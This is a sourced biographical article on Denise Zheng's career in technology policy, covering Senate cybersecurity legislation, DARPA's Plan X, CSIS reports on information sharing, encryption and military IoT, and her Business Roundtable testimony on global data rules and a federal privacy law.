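# Denise Zheng: career in technology policy, from the Senate and CSIS to Business Roundtable and Accenture

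## Education and early work in the Senate, industry and defense research

Denise E. Zheng is an American technology policy specialist who works on cybersecurity, data privacy and artificial intelligence. She was on the staff of a US Senate committee by 2010 and later worked for a software company, a military research program, a think tank, a business lobby and the consultancy Accenture, where she became chief AI officer of the subsidiary that serves the US government.

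A committee staffer works for senators, drafting bills, preparing hearings and checking how federal agencies run their programs. A think tank publishes research and holds events, hoping to influence policy. A CEO association lobbies for positions its member chief executives share. A federal contractor does paid work for a government agency without being its employee.

Three sources give firm dates for Zheng's career. Pay records in LegiStorm's *Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee*, part of a commercial database on Congress, show that she worked on the committee's staff. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank on foreign and security policy, announced her promotion in February 2017 and said she had joined in 2014 (CSIS, 2017). Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large US companies, announced her arrival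 that August (Business Roundtable, 2017). The other dates are inferences from the order in which her biographies list her posts.

| Dates | Employer | Post | Basis for the dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| By October 2010 to at least September 2012 | Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee | Professional staff member, minority | Documented (LegiStorm); exact first and last days unknown |
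| Between late 2012 and 2014 | CA Technologies | Director for global government relations and cybersecurity policy | Inferred |
| After CA Technologies, until 2014 at the latest | DARPA's Plan X, as a contractor | Chief of staff and lead science and engineering technical adviser | Inferred |
| 2014 to August 2017 | CSIS | Senior fellow and deputy director, then from February 2017 director, of what is now the Technology Policy Program | Documented (CSIS, Business Roundtable) |
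| From August 2017 | Business Roundtable | Vice president | Start documented (Business Roundtable) |
| After Business Roundtable | Accenture, then Accenture Federal Services | Several, most recently chief AI officer | Order inferred from later biographies |

### Education

Zheng holds a bachelor's degree in economics and political science from the University of Michigan. She also studied government at the London School of Economics, according to George Mason University's *Denise E. Zheng*, an undated profile from her Business Roundtable years. Business Roundtable lists her subjects at the school as economics and government. Neither source mentions a degree from the school.

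The same two sources differ a little more on her studies at the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies (SAIS). George Mason University says she completed "graduate coursework" in security studies, while Business Roundtable says she has a "graduate certificate" in international studies. Both may be true, since universities award certificates for a set of courses that falls short of a master's degree, but coursework alone is not a credential. Neither source says she earned a master's.

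Zheng probably finished her MBA at the Wharton School after August 2017, since neither of the Business Roundtable biographies mentions Wharton. Workday's *Denise Zheng*, a speaker biography from her time as chief AI officer, lists the MBA. NACD's *Denise Zheng*, from the same period, lists Wharton without naming the degree. Both later biographies also list her schools together as the places of her "bachelor's and graduate studies", which could suggest that she has graduate degrees from London and SAIS. The older, more exact biographies do not support this.

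### The Senate committee and its cybersecurity bill

LegiStorm lists Zheng on the minority staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee from October 1, 2010 to September 30, 2012. Both dates are the edges of six-month reporting periods, so she may have started earlier and left later. Republicans were then in the minority, and their senior member on the committee was Susan Collins of Maine. The staff list in the committee's *Protecting Cyberspace* (2012), the printed record of a May 2011 hearing, confirms the post. The list for a February 2012 hearing also confirms it, but misprints her name as "Denise F. Zheng".

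Her Senate work is known mostly from later employers. CSIS called her "a principal in drafting and negotiations for comprehensive cybersecurity legislation". Six months later, Business Roundtable wrote more modestly that she "helped draft" it. Both add that she conducted oversight of critical infrastructure protection programs, spectrum auctions (the government's sales of rights to radio frequencies), privacy and federal computer systems. Only RSA Conference's *Denise Zheng*, a speaker page from a security industry event, identifies the legislation as the Cybersecurity Act of 2012.

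That bill was the last in a series that began with S. 3480, the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act. The committee's chairman, Joseph Lieberman, introduced it on June 10, 2010, with Collins and the Democrat Thomas Carper, according to the Congressional Record's *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions* (2010). S. 3480 would have set up a White House office to write a national cyberspace strategy and coordinate federal policy. It would also have created a national center to lead the protection of public and private networks, as the law firm ZwillGen explained in *New Cybersecurity Bill Introduced in the Senate*.

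Zheng's part in the 2010 bill is uncertain. The three senators had worked on the text for more than a year before the committee approved it on June 24, according to the committee's *Senators Lieberman, Collins, Carper Highlight Privacy, Civil Liberties Protections in Cybersecurity Legislation*. Most of that drafting therefore came before the pay records first show her in the job. She was on the staff by December 15, when Lieberman reported an amended version to the full Senate. The session ended before the Senate took it up.

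The senators tried again in February 2011 with a very similar bill, S. 413. Several other committees had internet bills of their own, and the majority leader, Harry Reid, directed them all to produce a single bill. The result was the Cybersecurity Act, S. 2105, in February 2012. The committee's own history, *Cybersecurity*, sets out this sequence. Zheng was on the staff from the amended 2010 text through the 2012 bill.

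For industry, the main provisions of these bills placed duties on companies that run critical infrastructure. Under the 2011 version, as Lieberman described it at the May hearing, the Department of Homeland Security would identify the computer systems that control infrastructure such as power plants, electric grids and pipelines. The owners would write plans to protect those systems, and the department would review the plans. The White House's rival proposal left the review to accredited outside evaluators. Another difference, Collins said, was that the committee's bill offered companies protection from liability if they stayed in compliance.

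The 2012 bill was more explicit about who would be covered and what would happen to them. Lieberman went through it at a hearing that February, printed as the committee's *Securing America's Future* (2012):

- The duties would apply only to systems whose loss could cause mass casualties, the evacuation of major population centers, the collapse of financial markets or serious damage to national security.
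- The department would work out performance requirements with the operators, who could then meet them with any hardware or software they liked.
- A company that could show it already met high standards would be exempt.
- A company that failed to meet the requirements would face civil penalties.

Owners would also have had to certify their security measures and might have faced government or third-party assessments, according to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq (2012).

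The longest-running objection to the bills was that they would create an internet "kill switch". Early versions had a section on the president's powers in a cyber emergency, and critics took it to mean that the president could shut the internet down. Lieberman insisted that they had misread it. The sponsors first added an explicit ban on any shutdown, and by 2012 they had dropped the whole section because, Lieberman said, it was not worth the delay. The critics did not clearly gain from this, because the section would also have limited how long emergency measures could last and required reports to Congress, and the administration believed that it already had the necessary emergency authority. Collins had complained in 2011 that the administration was relying on a communications law from 1934.

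The other main objection was to regulation itself. Some senators doubted that any new rules were needed and wanted a narrower bill on federal agencies' own security, research and the sharing of threat information. Some businesses said the requirements would hurt the economy. Collins replied that private companies owned 85 percent of the country's critical infrastructure, and that the rules would cover particular systems rather than whole companies. She noted that some witnesses thought the sponsors had narrowed their bill too much. Some members also asked for more study and more committee sessions, but Collins answered that the committee had already held ten hearings since 2005. This account of the objections comes from a sponsor of the bill. ZwillGen's report on the hearing, *Dire Warnings (And a Few Fireworks) at Committee Hearing* (2012), named the Republican John McCain in particular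 among those whose comments contradicted Lieberman's claim to have struck the right balance.

In July 2012 the sponsors introduced a revised version, S. 3414, to win over opponents. On August 2 the Senate voted 52 to 46 in favor of ending debate, eight votes short of the 60 required, and the bill went no further. According to the committee's history, which is the losing side's account, the bill failed because opponents conceded nothing in the last days of negotiation.

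James A. Lewis, who ran the technology program at CSIS, testified at the February hearing. Zheng joined CSIS two years later, and Lewis and others welcomed her promotion in 2017.

### CA Technologies

CA Technologies, Zheng's next employer, supported the bill while she was still on the Senate staff. The committee's list of documents includes letters of support from the company dated February and July 2012. In one letter to the committee, Stephen Savage, the company's head of government relations, acknowledged that the bill was already prompting "alternative approaches" and offered CA's expertise to improve it. Committee staff in Washington commonly move to companies with an interest in their committee's bills, and nothing suggests that Zheng's move was irregular.

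Zheng was director for global government relations and cybersecurity policy at CA Technologies, which made software that large organizations use to develop, run and secure their systems. The company told a House committee that it had 11,000 employees (CA Technologies, 2016). Zheng advised its executives on cybersecurity, supply chain risk (the risk that a supplier's component brings in a flaw or a back door) and software assurance, which means the grounds for confidence that a program does what it should and contains no planted or accidental weaknesses.

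The post was a policy job. A colleague who later held the same kind of position dealt directly with policymakers in the US and abroad, according to Government Executive's *Jamie Brown, Director of Global Government Relations* (2017). Zheng also sat on three industry bodies: the Information Technology Sector Coordinating Council, the industry's main channel to the government on security; the Information Technology Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which lets companies warn one another about threats; and SAFECode, which promotes methods for writing secure software. NACD's later biography shortens her title to "director for cybersecurity", which omits government relations and makes the job sound more technical than it was.

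No source gives dates for the CA post. CSIS and Business Roundtable both place it directly before Plan X and list the Senate job after it, in what looks like reverse chronological order. If so, she worked at CA and then on Plan X between the end of September 2012 and some point in 2014, for at most 27 months in total.

### Plan X

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, announced Plan X in May 2012, according to Pellerin (2014) in *DARPA’s Plan X Uses New Technologies to ‘See’ Cyber Effects*, a Defense Department news story. According to DARPA's *What is the Plan X program?*, the aim was to create platforms to "plan for, conduct, and assess cyberwarfare in a manner similar to kinetic warfare". Kinetic warfare uses physical force. An officer planning an air raid has maps, a way to build the plan and a way to tell afterwards whether it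 worked. Plan X was meant to supply the equivalent for operations on computer networks.

DARPA asked for proposals in five areas, which Inside Defense listed:

- the architecture of the whole system
- analysis of the "cyber battlespace", meaning the networks on which an operation takes place
- tools for constructing a mission
- tools for executing it
- interfaces that people could use intuitively

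Accounts differed on whether this was offensive work. Nextgov's *Pentagon to bolster networks and cyberattack capabilities with ‘Plan X’* (2012) interpreted the contract documents as groundwork for launching malware and spying tools against foreign networks. That October, DARPA stated in a release quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine that it was "explicitly not funding" research into vulnerabilities or new cyber weapons. Defense Daily's *Goal Of DARPA’s ‘Plan X’ Is To Make Cyber Warfare More Manageable* still called it a "cyber-offense research program" and reported remarks by DARPA's director, Arati Prabhakar, about making such operations more predictable.

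The two descriptions can be reconciled. DARPA was funding a system for conducting cyberwarfare and not the weapons themselves, but an attacker could use that system with weapons made by others. DARPA left national policymakers to decide how to use the results. The language had softened by 2017, when DEFTECH's *DARPA Programs Create Defense Systems for Data, Networks* presented Plan X as a "cyber mission framework tool" for commanders, planners and operators. The program is now complete.

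Zheng was chief of staff and lead science and engineering technical adviser for the DARPA program. A DARPA program manager runs each program, and contractors in advisory posts typically help the manager judge proposals, track the funded teams' progress and prepare briefings. A chief of staff coordinates that work, so her job was probably closer to managing research than to doing it, though her biographies list no specific work she did there. She was still at the Senate when DARPA was drawing up the program's aims, so she almost certainly joined after they were settled.

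Her biographies describe the post differently. In February 2017, CSIS called Plan X a "foundational cyber warfare program" and did not mention that Zheng was a contractor. Business Roundtable, that August, and George Mason University used the same phrase but said she was a contractor. Workday's biography calls Plan X a "foundational cyber and AI program" and omits the contract, as well as her years at the Senate and CA. NACD uses neither phrase and places Plan X in DARPA's Information Innovation Office.

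The contractor detail appears in some accounts and not others, so its absence means little. The addition of AI is harder to reconcile with the record. DARPA's statement of the program's purpose is about cyberwarfare and does not mention AI, and DARPA's *Plan X*, archived in October 2016, has the same wording. AI is also not one of the five areas in which DARPA sought proposals. Some of the software for analyzing networks may well have used machine learning, but "cyber and AI program" fits the job Zheng held when Workday published the biography better than it fits DARPA's account of Plan X.

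## CSIS, 2014 to 2017: cybersecurity research and a first turn to AI

Zheng rejoined CSIS in 2014. She had previously been program manager of its Technology and Public Policy Program and had managed its Cybersecurity Commission, according to the author note in *The Effect of Encryption on Lawful Access to Communications and Data* (2017), by Lewis, Zheng and Carter. The note gives no dates, but she probably held this earlier job before she went to the Senate, because the note lists it after her Senate post, apparently in reverse chronological order, and CSIS dates its first set of cybersecurity recommendations to 2008.

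In 2014 she became a senior fellow and deputy director of the Strategic Technologies Program under James A. Lewis. CSIS had renamed it the Technology Policy Program by the time it announced her promotion to director on February 9, 2017. Lewis stayed on as a senior vice president in the program. On August 9, Business Roundtable announced that she had joined its staff, so she was director for about six months. She spent most of her three years at CSIS as deputy director, so biographies that call her only the program's director are misleading.

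CSIS takes no policy positions and attributes the views in its reports to their authors. Zheng co-wrote at least three CSIS reports during these years.

### Cyber threat information sharing

If a company under cyberattack quickly shares details such as the internet address the attack came from or a copy of the malicious program, other companies can block the same attack. Calls for more of this sharing dominated Washington's cybersecurity debate from about 2009 to the end of 2015, as Sedenberg and Dempsey (2018) recount in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Governance Structures*, and policymakers often discussed it as a panacea. Several bills had nonetheless failed. According to the project page for CSIS's *Cyber Threat Information Sharing*, the causes were disputes over privacy, law enforcement's access to the information, and antitrust law, which can make companies wary of exchanging information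 with competitors.

Lewis and Zheng, in *Cyber Threat Information Sharing*, asked what Congress and the administration should do about these obstacles. Their evidence came mainly from discussion. CSIS held three roundtables between December 2014 and February 2015 with people from government, industry and privacy groups, and published the report in early March. It contained 11 recommendations. The Simons Center's *CSIS report provides recommendations on cyber threat information sharing* lists six of them, including these:

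- Companies should share with one another, with only a minimal role for the government.
- New arrangements should build on the sharing organizations that already exist.
- Public records requests should not reach information that companies give the government voluntarily, and nobody should be able to use it in civil lawsuits or regulation.
- Law enforcement should use it only for cybersecurity and a limited set of other purposes.
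- Companies that monitor their systems and share information in good faith should have protection from civil and criminal liability.

The project's funders had a stake in its conclusions. They were the American Bankers Association, the Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation, Soltra, and the financial industry's information sharing center, one of the existing organizations the authors wanted to build on. That does not make the advice wrong, and Nojeim (2015), a privacy advocate at the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), also advised a Senate committee that January to build on existing organizations.

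Privacy groups objected most strongly to letting the information reach the government. That July, CDT (2015) complained that the Senate's bill authorized companies to share information with many federal agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA). Lewis and Zheng had a partial answer. They wanted companies to share mostly with each other, and they wanted limits on what law enforcement could do with the rest. But they also wanted to shield companies from lawsuits, which would have left customers with few ways to enforce those limits themselves.

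According to The Simons Center, Lewis and Zheng wrote that sharing was not "an end in itself". They advised the government and industry to decide what sharing was for, then design arrangements to fit that purpose.

Congress soon gave companies much of the legal protection in the report. President Obama signed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act on December 18, 2015. The act authorizes companies to monitor their own systems and protects companies that share information against liability and public records requests, according to *New Federal Guidance on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2016), a guide for company lawyers. It is hard to say whether Lewis and Zheng influenced the law, because earlier bills had also offered liability protection.

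Lewis and Zheng's caution about sharing threat information for its own sake has held up fairly well. The Department of Homeland Security started an automated sharing program in 2016. Two years later, a department official told CyberScoop that only six organizations outside the federal government were using it to send in threat information. That figure covers only one channel and leaves out sharing between companies, which Lewis and Zheng most wanted.

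The law, which provided the legal protection Zheng had argued for, came up for renewal in 2025, and CSIS published a commentary defending it, *Why Congress Must Protect Cyber Sharing*. Congress then let the authorization lapse twice in five months and passed only a short extension each time, according to *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (March 2026), published by the think tank CNAS. CNAS argued that the repeated lapses were undermining the certainty that companies and agencies need.

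### The military and the Internet of Things

*Leveraging the Internet of Things for a More Efficient and Effective Military* (2015) is probably the best guide to Zheng's own thinking at CSIS, because she is its first author, ahead of her colleague William A. Carter. The Internet of Things means everyday objects with small computers in them that can sense their surroundings, send data and act on it. In Zheng and Carter's view, a true system had to analyze the data its sensors collected and act on the results.

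They interviewed 29 executives and experts from government and industry to learn where the US military could make better use of this technology. The military had pioneered much of it. Its chain of underwater microphones for tracking Soviet submarines, for example, was an early sensor network. They found that by 2015 the military was still ahead in combat systems, some of which could detect a threat and fire on it automatically, but far behind business in everyday operations. Staff often entered data by hand, and the department left much of what it collected unanalyzed.

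Security was the biggest obstacle, because many simple devices give an enemy many ways in. Commanders were also reluctant to spend tight budgets for savings that might come later. The department's rules on intellectual property and exports deterred some of the most innovative technology companies.

Zheng and Carter recommended starting with uses that businesses had already tried. Sensors on vehicles could warn of failing parts, and tracking the fleet in real time could cut fuel costs by up to 25 percent. Tags on individual items would let units order supplies on demand. For the longer term, they wanted common technical standards, security measures that would work across many commercial devices, and better connections where an enemy was trying to block them. They also wanted the military to hold open technology fairs in Silicon Valley and ask companies what they could offer, instead of handing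 them fixed requirements.

Some of the estimated savings look optimistic. Smart thermostats had saved consumers 10 to 15 percent on heating and cooling, and the report estimated that half of that would save the department $700 million a year. That would require the department to spend roughly $9 billion to $14 billion a year on heating and cooling, and the report's summary does not show that it did. The case for more connectivity may still be sound, but AT&T, which paid for the work, sells wireless connections and stood to benefit.

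When the report came out, Defense Department official Richard Hale said the military needed the advantage these devices would bring but would have to adopt them "fairly thoughtfully" and with industry, according to MeriTalk's *DoD’s Richard Hale Discusses Internet of Scary Things*.

### Encryption and lawful access

CSIS launched the encryption report on February 8, 2017, the day before it announced Zheng's promotion. The report examined whether the government should restrict encryption that only the user can undo. It is credited to Lewis, Zheng and Carter, in that order, with no indication of who wrote which part.

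Lewis and colleagues called this "unrecoverable" encryption, meaning that even the company that made the product cannot unlock the data. With recoverable encryption, a third party such as an email provider can unlock the data, so police with a warrant can obtain it. Police worried about the use of unrecoverable encryption in messaging apps such as WhatsApp and in phones that encrypt everything stored on them. Lewis and colleagues estimated that it already put about 18 percent of the world's communications traffic and about 47 percent of mobile devices in the United States out of police reach.

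They then looked for evidence of harm to investigations:

- Courts ordered more than 14,500 wiretaps from 2012 to 2015. Investigators met encryption they could not break in 30 of them, or 0.2 percent.
- The FBI testified in April 2016 that it had seized more than 3,000 phones in six months. By the authors' calculation, it could not get into about 120.
- The Manhattan district attorney's office had 423 phones that it could not open, about a third of all those it seized over two years.
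- In six major terrorist attacks, from Mumbai to Brussels, the authors found no evidence that encryption had played a decisive part.

They concluded that the risk to public safety did not yet justify restrictions or rules on how companies design their products. Such rules would also be easy to avoid, since 546 of the 846 encryption products in one survey came from outside the United States. They suggested that the FBI invest in technical resources and in skilled hackers to break into particular devices under court supervision. They also wanted countries to handle each other's requests for evidence faster, since these routinely took 15 to 18 months.

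The authors thought that critics had overstated how much a ban on unrecoverable encryption would damage cybersecurity, and wrote that citizens have no right to total privacy. They also expected the market to keep shifting toward unrecoverable products and warned that the time for finding a balance was limited. The report's two funders were the Smith Richardson Foundation and BSA, a trade association of software companies with an obvious interest in avoiding rules on product design.

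The wiretap figure is the weakest part of the case. Police told the researchers that they often did not request a wiretap when they knew a suspect was using an app they could not read, so 0.2 percent is almost certainly too low as a measure of the problem. The paper's chart also shows that the problem was changing, with encryption defeating investigators in 4 of the 67 wiretaps where they encountered it in 2012 and in 11 of 13 in 2015. These numbers are small, but they support the FBI's argument that the past was a poor guide. The paper acknowledges that its data was incomplete, and failing to find evidence of an unbearable risk is a weaker result than showing that the risk is bearable.

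At a discussion marking the report's release, the FBI's general counsel, James A. Baker, said that between October and December 2016 the bureau could not get into 1,245 of the 2,870 devices it had seized, according to MIT Technology Review's *This Is Why Encryption Is Such a Headache for Lawmakers*. That is 43 percent, compared with about 4 percent in the testimony used in the report. The FBI later told lawmakers that it could not open nearly 7,800 devices in 2017, but the true number was between 1,000 and 2,000, according to a May 2018 Washington Post story cited by Engine, an advocacy group. The FBI blamed programming errors and its use of three databases, which could count one phone several times. The same problems may have inflated Baker's figure.

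### The Cyber Policy Task Force

In January 2017, a month before the encryption report, CSIS published *From Awareness to Action*, its Cyber Policy Task Force's advice on cybersecurity for the incoming Trump administration. The task force had started in late 2014 and worked in two groups, one in Washington and one in Silicon Valley. Its four cochairs were the Democratic senator Sheldon Whitehouse, the Republican congressman Michael McCaul, the former White House technology official Karen Evans for Washington, and the security entrepreneur Sameer Bhalotra for Silicon Valley. The report summarized the most important of the groups' 220 recommendations.

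Zheng's documented role was small. CSIS's roster lists her as one of 36 East Coast members. Lewis was executive director, with Gary Belvin of Google and Davis Hake of CSIS as directors under him. Her name does not appear in the report. She may have done more as deputy head of Lewis's program, but there is no basis for crediting her with the task force's conclusions.

The task force thought that the Obama administration had relied too much on the private sector to solve the problem by itself. It wanted the White House to lead, to impose consequences on foreign attackers and to give companies at home stronger reasons to protect themselves. Its main recommendations included:

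- using sanctions and indictments to deter attackers, and penalizing countries that refuse to cooperate against cybercrime
- creating a separate cybersecurity agency within the Department of Homeland Security
- holding critical infrastructure to high standards, with compulsion "where appropriate"
- passing a national law on data breaches and setting up a data protection division at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency
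- spending perhaps $50 million on rewards for researchers who find software flaws

A few members wanted the Defense Department to take a larger and perhaps leading role in protecting critical infrastructure, but a large majority preferred a civilian agency, partly because companies would cooperate with it more readily.

The task force agreed with the report Zheng was about to publish on encryption, and no one in either group thought the risk justified restrictions. It was much less enthusiastic about information sharing than Lewis and Zheng had been in 2015. It listed statements about strengthening sharing among the outdated ideas that lead to "policy dead ends" and called sharing "of limited value", although it still wanted Homeland Security to become the hub for it. Lewis led the task force and directed the program that ran both projects, so his emphasis had probably changed, but it is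 unknown whether Zheng's had.

### AI and press commentary

CSIS announced in February 2017 that the program under Zheng would continue its work on cybersecurity and expand into AI, self-driving vehicles and the future of privacy and security on the internet. This announcement is the earliest clear link between Zheng and AI. She left six months later, and it is unclear how much of the AI work she had started by then.

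Of her three reports, the one on the Internet of Things comes closest to AI, though none is about it. In that report, Zheng and Carter named machine learning among the advances that let organizations turn data into useful knowledge. They also thought the military was missing much of the technology's value because few of its systems could respond without a person. They were interested in speed, precision and cost, and saw possible enemy attacks on the devices as the main danger.

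According to her George Mason University profile, Zheng's writing has appeared in the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal, and CNN, the BBC, CBS and NPR have interviewed her. The profile gives no titles, dates or subjects. It was written during her time at Business Roundtable, so much of the commentary probably comes from her CSIS years, but the profile is not evidence that she was speaking publicly about AI. It also credits her with reports on US-China relations, soft power and civil space policy, again without dates.

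## Business Roundtable from 2017: global internet rules and a federal privacy law

In August 2017 Zheng became a vice president of Business Roundtable and oversaw its Technology, Internet and Innovation Committee. Much of the job was helping more than 200 chief executives agree on technology policy and then presenting their position to Congress and the press. She testified to Congress in 2018 and 2019 on behalf of the association, presenting its position. She may well have agreed with that position, but the testimony is not good evidence of what she would have written on her own.

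The date Zheng left Business Roundtable is unknown. The last dated record of her in the job is a panel on September 11, 2019, and she later moved to Accenture. By June 2026, Amy Shuart held Zheng's former title, vice president for technology and innovation.

### The 2018 Senate testimony

On July 31, 2018, Zheng testified to a Senate Commerce subcommittee about how other countries govern the internet. She argued in *Testimony of Denise E. Zheng* (2018) that governments were writing rules on data, security and privacy without coordinating them, so companies operating in many countries had to meet overlapping or conflicting requirements. She said this raised costs, made investment riskier and hurt small companies most.

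China had the strictest data localization rules, which require companies to keep data inside a country. Its 2017 Cybersecurity Law required companies to store "personal" and "important" information in China and to pass a government security assessment before sending it abroad. On privacy, her main example was the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which had taken effect that May. The GDPR can apply to companies anywhere if they handle the personal data of people in the EU. Fines can reach 20 million euros or 4 percent of annual revenue, whichever is higher.

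Her figures came from other people's work:

- At least 34 countries had data localization requirements and about 120 had privacy laws. She cited a 2017 article from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) for both counts.
- The GDPR would cost Fortune 500 companies $7.8 billion, or about $16 million each. This came from a 2017 survey by IAPP and the accounting firm EY, so it was a forecast made before the law took effect.
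- Localization raised the cost of hosting data by 30 to 60 percent for the companies it affected, according to a 2015 report by Leviathan Security Group.

The $7.8 billion is weaker support for her argument than it seems, because it is the cost of obeying one strict law, and she was objecting to conflicts among many laws. A single worldwide law modeled on the GDPR might have cost these companies just as much. The figure also leaves out any benefit to the people whose data the law protects. The localization estimate supports her argument better, because a common rule could avoid the duplication of storing data separately in several countries.

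She also said that some companies were blocking European visitors because they could not justify the cost of compliance. At a House hearing the next year, two witnesses critical of the GDPR said that more than 1,000 American publishers, including the Chicago Tribune, had become unavailable in Europe (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *Protecting Consumer Privacy in the Era of Big Data*, 2020).

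Zheng named three parts of the GDPR that could hold back machine learning, in which software learns patterns from large amounts of data. Data minimization requires companies to collect no more personal data than a task needs, but developers often want as much as they can get. The rules on automated decisions limit which decisions about people companies may leave entirely to software. The right to erasure lets people make a company delete their data, which is a problem if the company has already trained a system on it.

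Zheng called the law's effect on machine learning "uncertain" and said some companies might decide not to use the technology. She named no company that had done so, and the law was only two months old. Her point about blockchain was more concrete, because a shared ledger that nobody can alter alone is hard to reconcile with a right to have entries deleted.

She told the senators that laws forcing companies to decrypt data or restricting encryption "erode security and privacy on the internet". This went further than her CSIS report the year before, which expressed more doubt about the damage to security. The change may only reflect whom she was speaking for.

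Business Roundtable had four recommendations for the US government:

- Build alliances with like-minded countries against protectionist technology rules.
- Lead the writing of international norms and standards, including for AI and other technologies that did not yet have rules.
- Align existing requirements across countries where possible.
- Protect the EU-US Privacy Shield, an arrangement for transferring personal data from Europe, by making its State Department ombudsperson permanent and confirming nominees to a US privacy oversight board.

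The third recommendation is in some tension with her criticism of the GDPR. The EU was promoting its law as a model, and Brazil and other Latin American countries were adopting or proposing much of it, which also aligned the rules, but on European terms. Business Roundtable wanted common rules that were less burdensome.

### The privacy proposal

Zheng had warned the senators that the United States could end up with its own patchwork. California had just passed a broad consumer privacy law, due to take effect in January 2020, and other states were considering bills. In December 2018 Business Roundtable published a proposal for a federal law.

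She described how the proposal began in an Associated Press interview, which infonews.ca republished as *Insider Q&A*. Member companies had told the association that summer they were concerned about keeping their customers' trust and about the growing number of state and foreign laws. Her team brought together the chief privacy officers of some of these companies to draft the proposal. She thought lawmakers were impressed that so many industries had agreed on it, because technology bills often fail when industries disagree. She acknowledged that the association rarely asks for more regulation, but said that "not all regulation is bad" and that companies wanted it to be consistent and predictable.

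On February 26, 2019 she presented the proposal to a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee. Her written statement, *Testimony of Denise E. Zheng* (2019), gave four objectives for a federal law:

- protect consumers' privacy and hold companies accountable
- leave room for innovation, with protections that depend on the risk and do not favor any technology
- replace differing state and federal approaches with one national standard
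- work alongside other countries' privacy laws, so that data can still cross borders

People would have a right to know what personal data a company collects, what it uses the data for and whether it shares it. They would have some control over the data, depending on how sensitive it is, and could stop a company from selling it. They could also see their data, correct it and have it deleted. There would be exceptions for purposes such as preventing fraud, protecting public health and delivering something the customer had asked for.

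The right to delete is notable because she had told the Senate seven months earlier that the GDPR's version could hold back new technology. She told the House that the association had studied the GDPR, California's law and other state proposals and tried to take the best from each. The exceptions may have made deletion easier for the association's members to accept.

Zheng was less definite about the details. Robin Kelly of Illinois asked whether companies should be barred from collecting some kinds of data at all. Zheng instead discussed which data should require a person's explicit consent, and gave precise location as an example. Darren Soto of Florida asked about letting people pay a fee instead of giving up their data. She said companies could choose to offer that, but requiring it by law would hurt innovation.

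### The case for preemption

Preemption means that a federal law replaces state laws on the same subject. Congress can instead set a minimum and let states add stronger protections. Business Roundtable wanted one standard that states could not add to.

At the hearing, Republican Fred Upton asked what companies thought of facing 30 or 40 different state standards. Zheng called that "simply unworkable". She said there were about 30 state proposals, many with very different approaches, and that protections would be inconsistent because people, devices and data constantly cross state lines. She also rejected the assumption that preempting state laws weakens privacy, saying a strong federal law would give many Americans protections they did not have.

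But a strong federal minimum without preemption would have given the same new rights to people in states with no privacy law, and California could have kept any stronger rules. Preemption adds uniformity, which matters more to a company that serves every state than to a customer who lives in one. It also prevents states from responding when a new technology creates a new problem. Zheng said a national law should not leave people with less protection than they already had, but whether it did would depend on what Congress wrote. Anna Eshoo, a Democrat who represented much of Silicon Valley, objected that people were calling for preemption before anyone had agreed on what the law should contain.

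Zheng's cleverest argument was that California's own law preempts city and county privacy rules, probably for the same reason she wanted a federal law to preempt California's. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks rules are always better when they are more local. But the California law that overrode local rules also gave residents new protections, and Congress had not yet passed any. The comparison also doesn't show that privacy rules should be set nationally.

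Every state has a law on when companies must tell customers about a data breach. Zheng later suggested, at the September 2019 panel transcribed in the Brookings Institution's *Protecting Information Privacy* (2019), that Congress might leave those laws in place, since disputes over breach notification had helped defeat earlier bills. This concession weakens the claim that differing state laws are unworkable, because companies were evidently managing to comply with 50 of them, whatever the cost.

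### Algorithms and discrimination

Marc Veasey, a Texas Democrat, asked at the House hearing how to keep online services free for poorer people while protecting them from abuse of their data. Zheng answered that companies should not use personal data to discriminate in employment, housing, lending, insurance or services. She said the hard part was distinguishing an algorithm that discriminates from one that shows Spanish-language ads to Spanish speakers. She had "significant concerns" about California's approach but offered to consider other proposals with the committee.

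Her example is good but covers only the easy part of the problem. Brandi Collins-Dexter of Color of Change, an online civil rights organization, had just told the subcommittee about a marketing category called "Speedy Dinero", for Hispanic communities in need of fast cash. A company could use the same information about language to offer someone a helpful service or an expensive loan. A workable test would therefore have to cover what companies offer people and how it affects them, as well as the data they use.

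Collins-Dexter also described car insurers that record how sharply people brake and what time of day they drive. Neither fact seems sensitive, but insurers use them to charge higher rates, and she said the people affected are usually working class. A company can disadvantage a racial group in the same way without recording anyone's race. Zheng did not suggest a way to tell discrimination from legitimate targeting.

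She also left open whether people should be able to see and correct inferences, meaning what a company works out about them from their data. Lisa Blunt Rochester of Delaware raised the question, recalling the story of Target sending coupons to the home of a pregnant teenager. Zheng said the association's members still needed to discuss it, and that the rights in their draft applied to "actual personal data". This left a large gap, because a company that uses machine learning may act on a prediction, and someone could correct every fact in their file without being able to challenge the prediction. Collins-Dexter thought people should be able to dispute inferences much as they dispute errors in a credit report.

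### The limits of self-regulation

Business Roundtable wanted a privacy law with legal rights and enforcement, but Zheng agreed with Upton that the law should also encourage self-regulatory programs. So did Collins-Dexter and Nuala O'Connor, who ran the privacy group CDT. O'Connor added that self-regulation had been revolutionary in 1999 but was no longer enough by itself.

Collins-Dexter was more critical. Color of Change had spent years talking with Facebook and other companies. Each time a company developed a new policy, she said, the problem turned out to be much larger than the company had first indicated. She wanted a law that had real enforcement and left states free to go further.

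O'Connor's main objection was to "notice and consent", the system in which companies publish a privacy policy and users click to accept it. The average person had about 80 apps on their phone, and the average app shared data with at least three other companies. By her count, that person had agreed to let at least 240 organizations use their data, too many to keep track of. She thought clearer notices would only add to the burden. CDT's draft bill would have prohibited companies from using certain sensitive data, such as fingerprints, for a second purpose, even with the customer's consent. The second use would have required an entirely separate transaction with the customer.

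This is a serious problem for Business Roundtable's proposal, which relied heavily on people using their rights. O'Connor also wanted people to have access, correction and deletion rights, and she supported a strong federal standard. But a right that people must exercise against 240 organizations, one at a time, does little to protect them without limits on what those organizations may do.

### The Brookings panel

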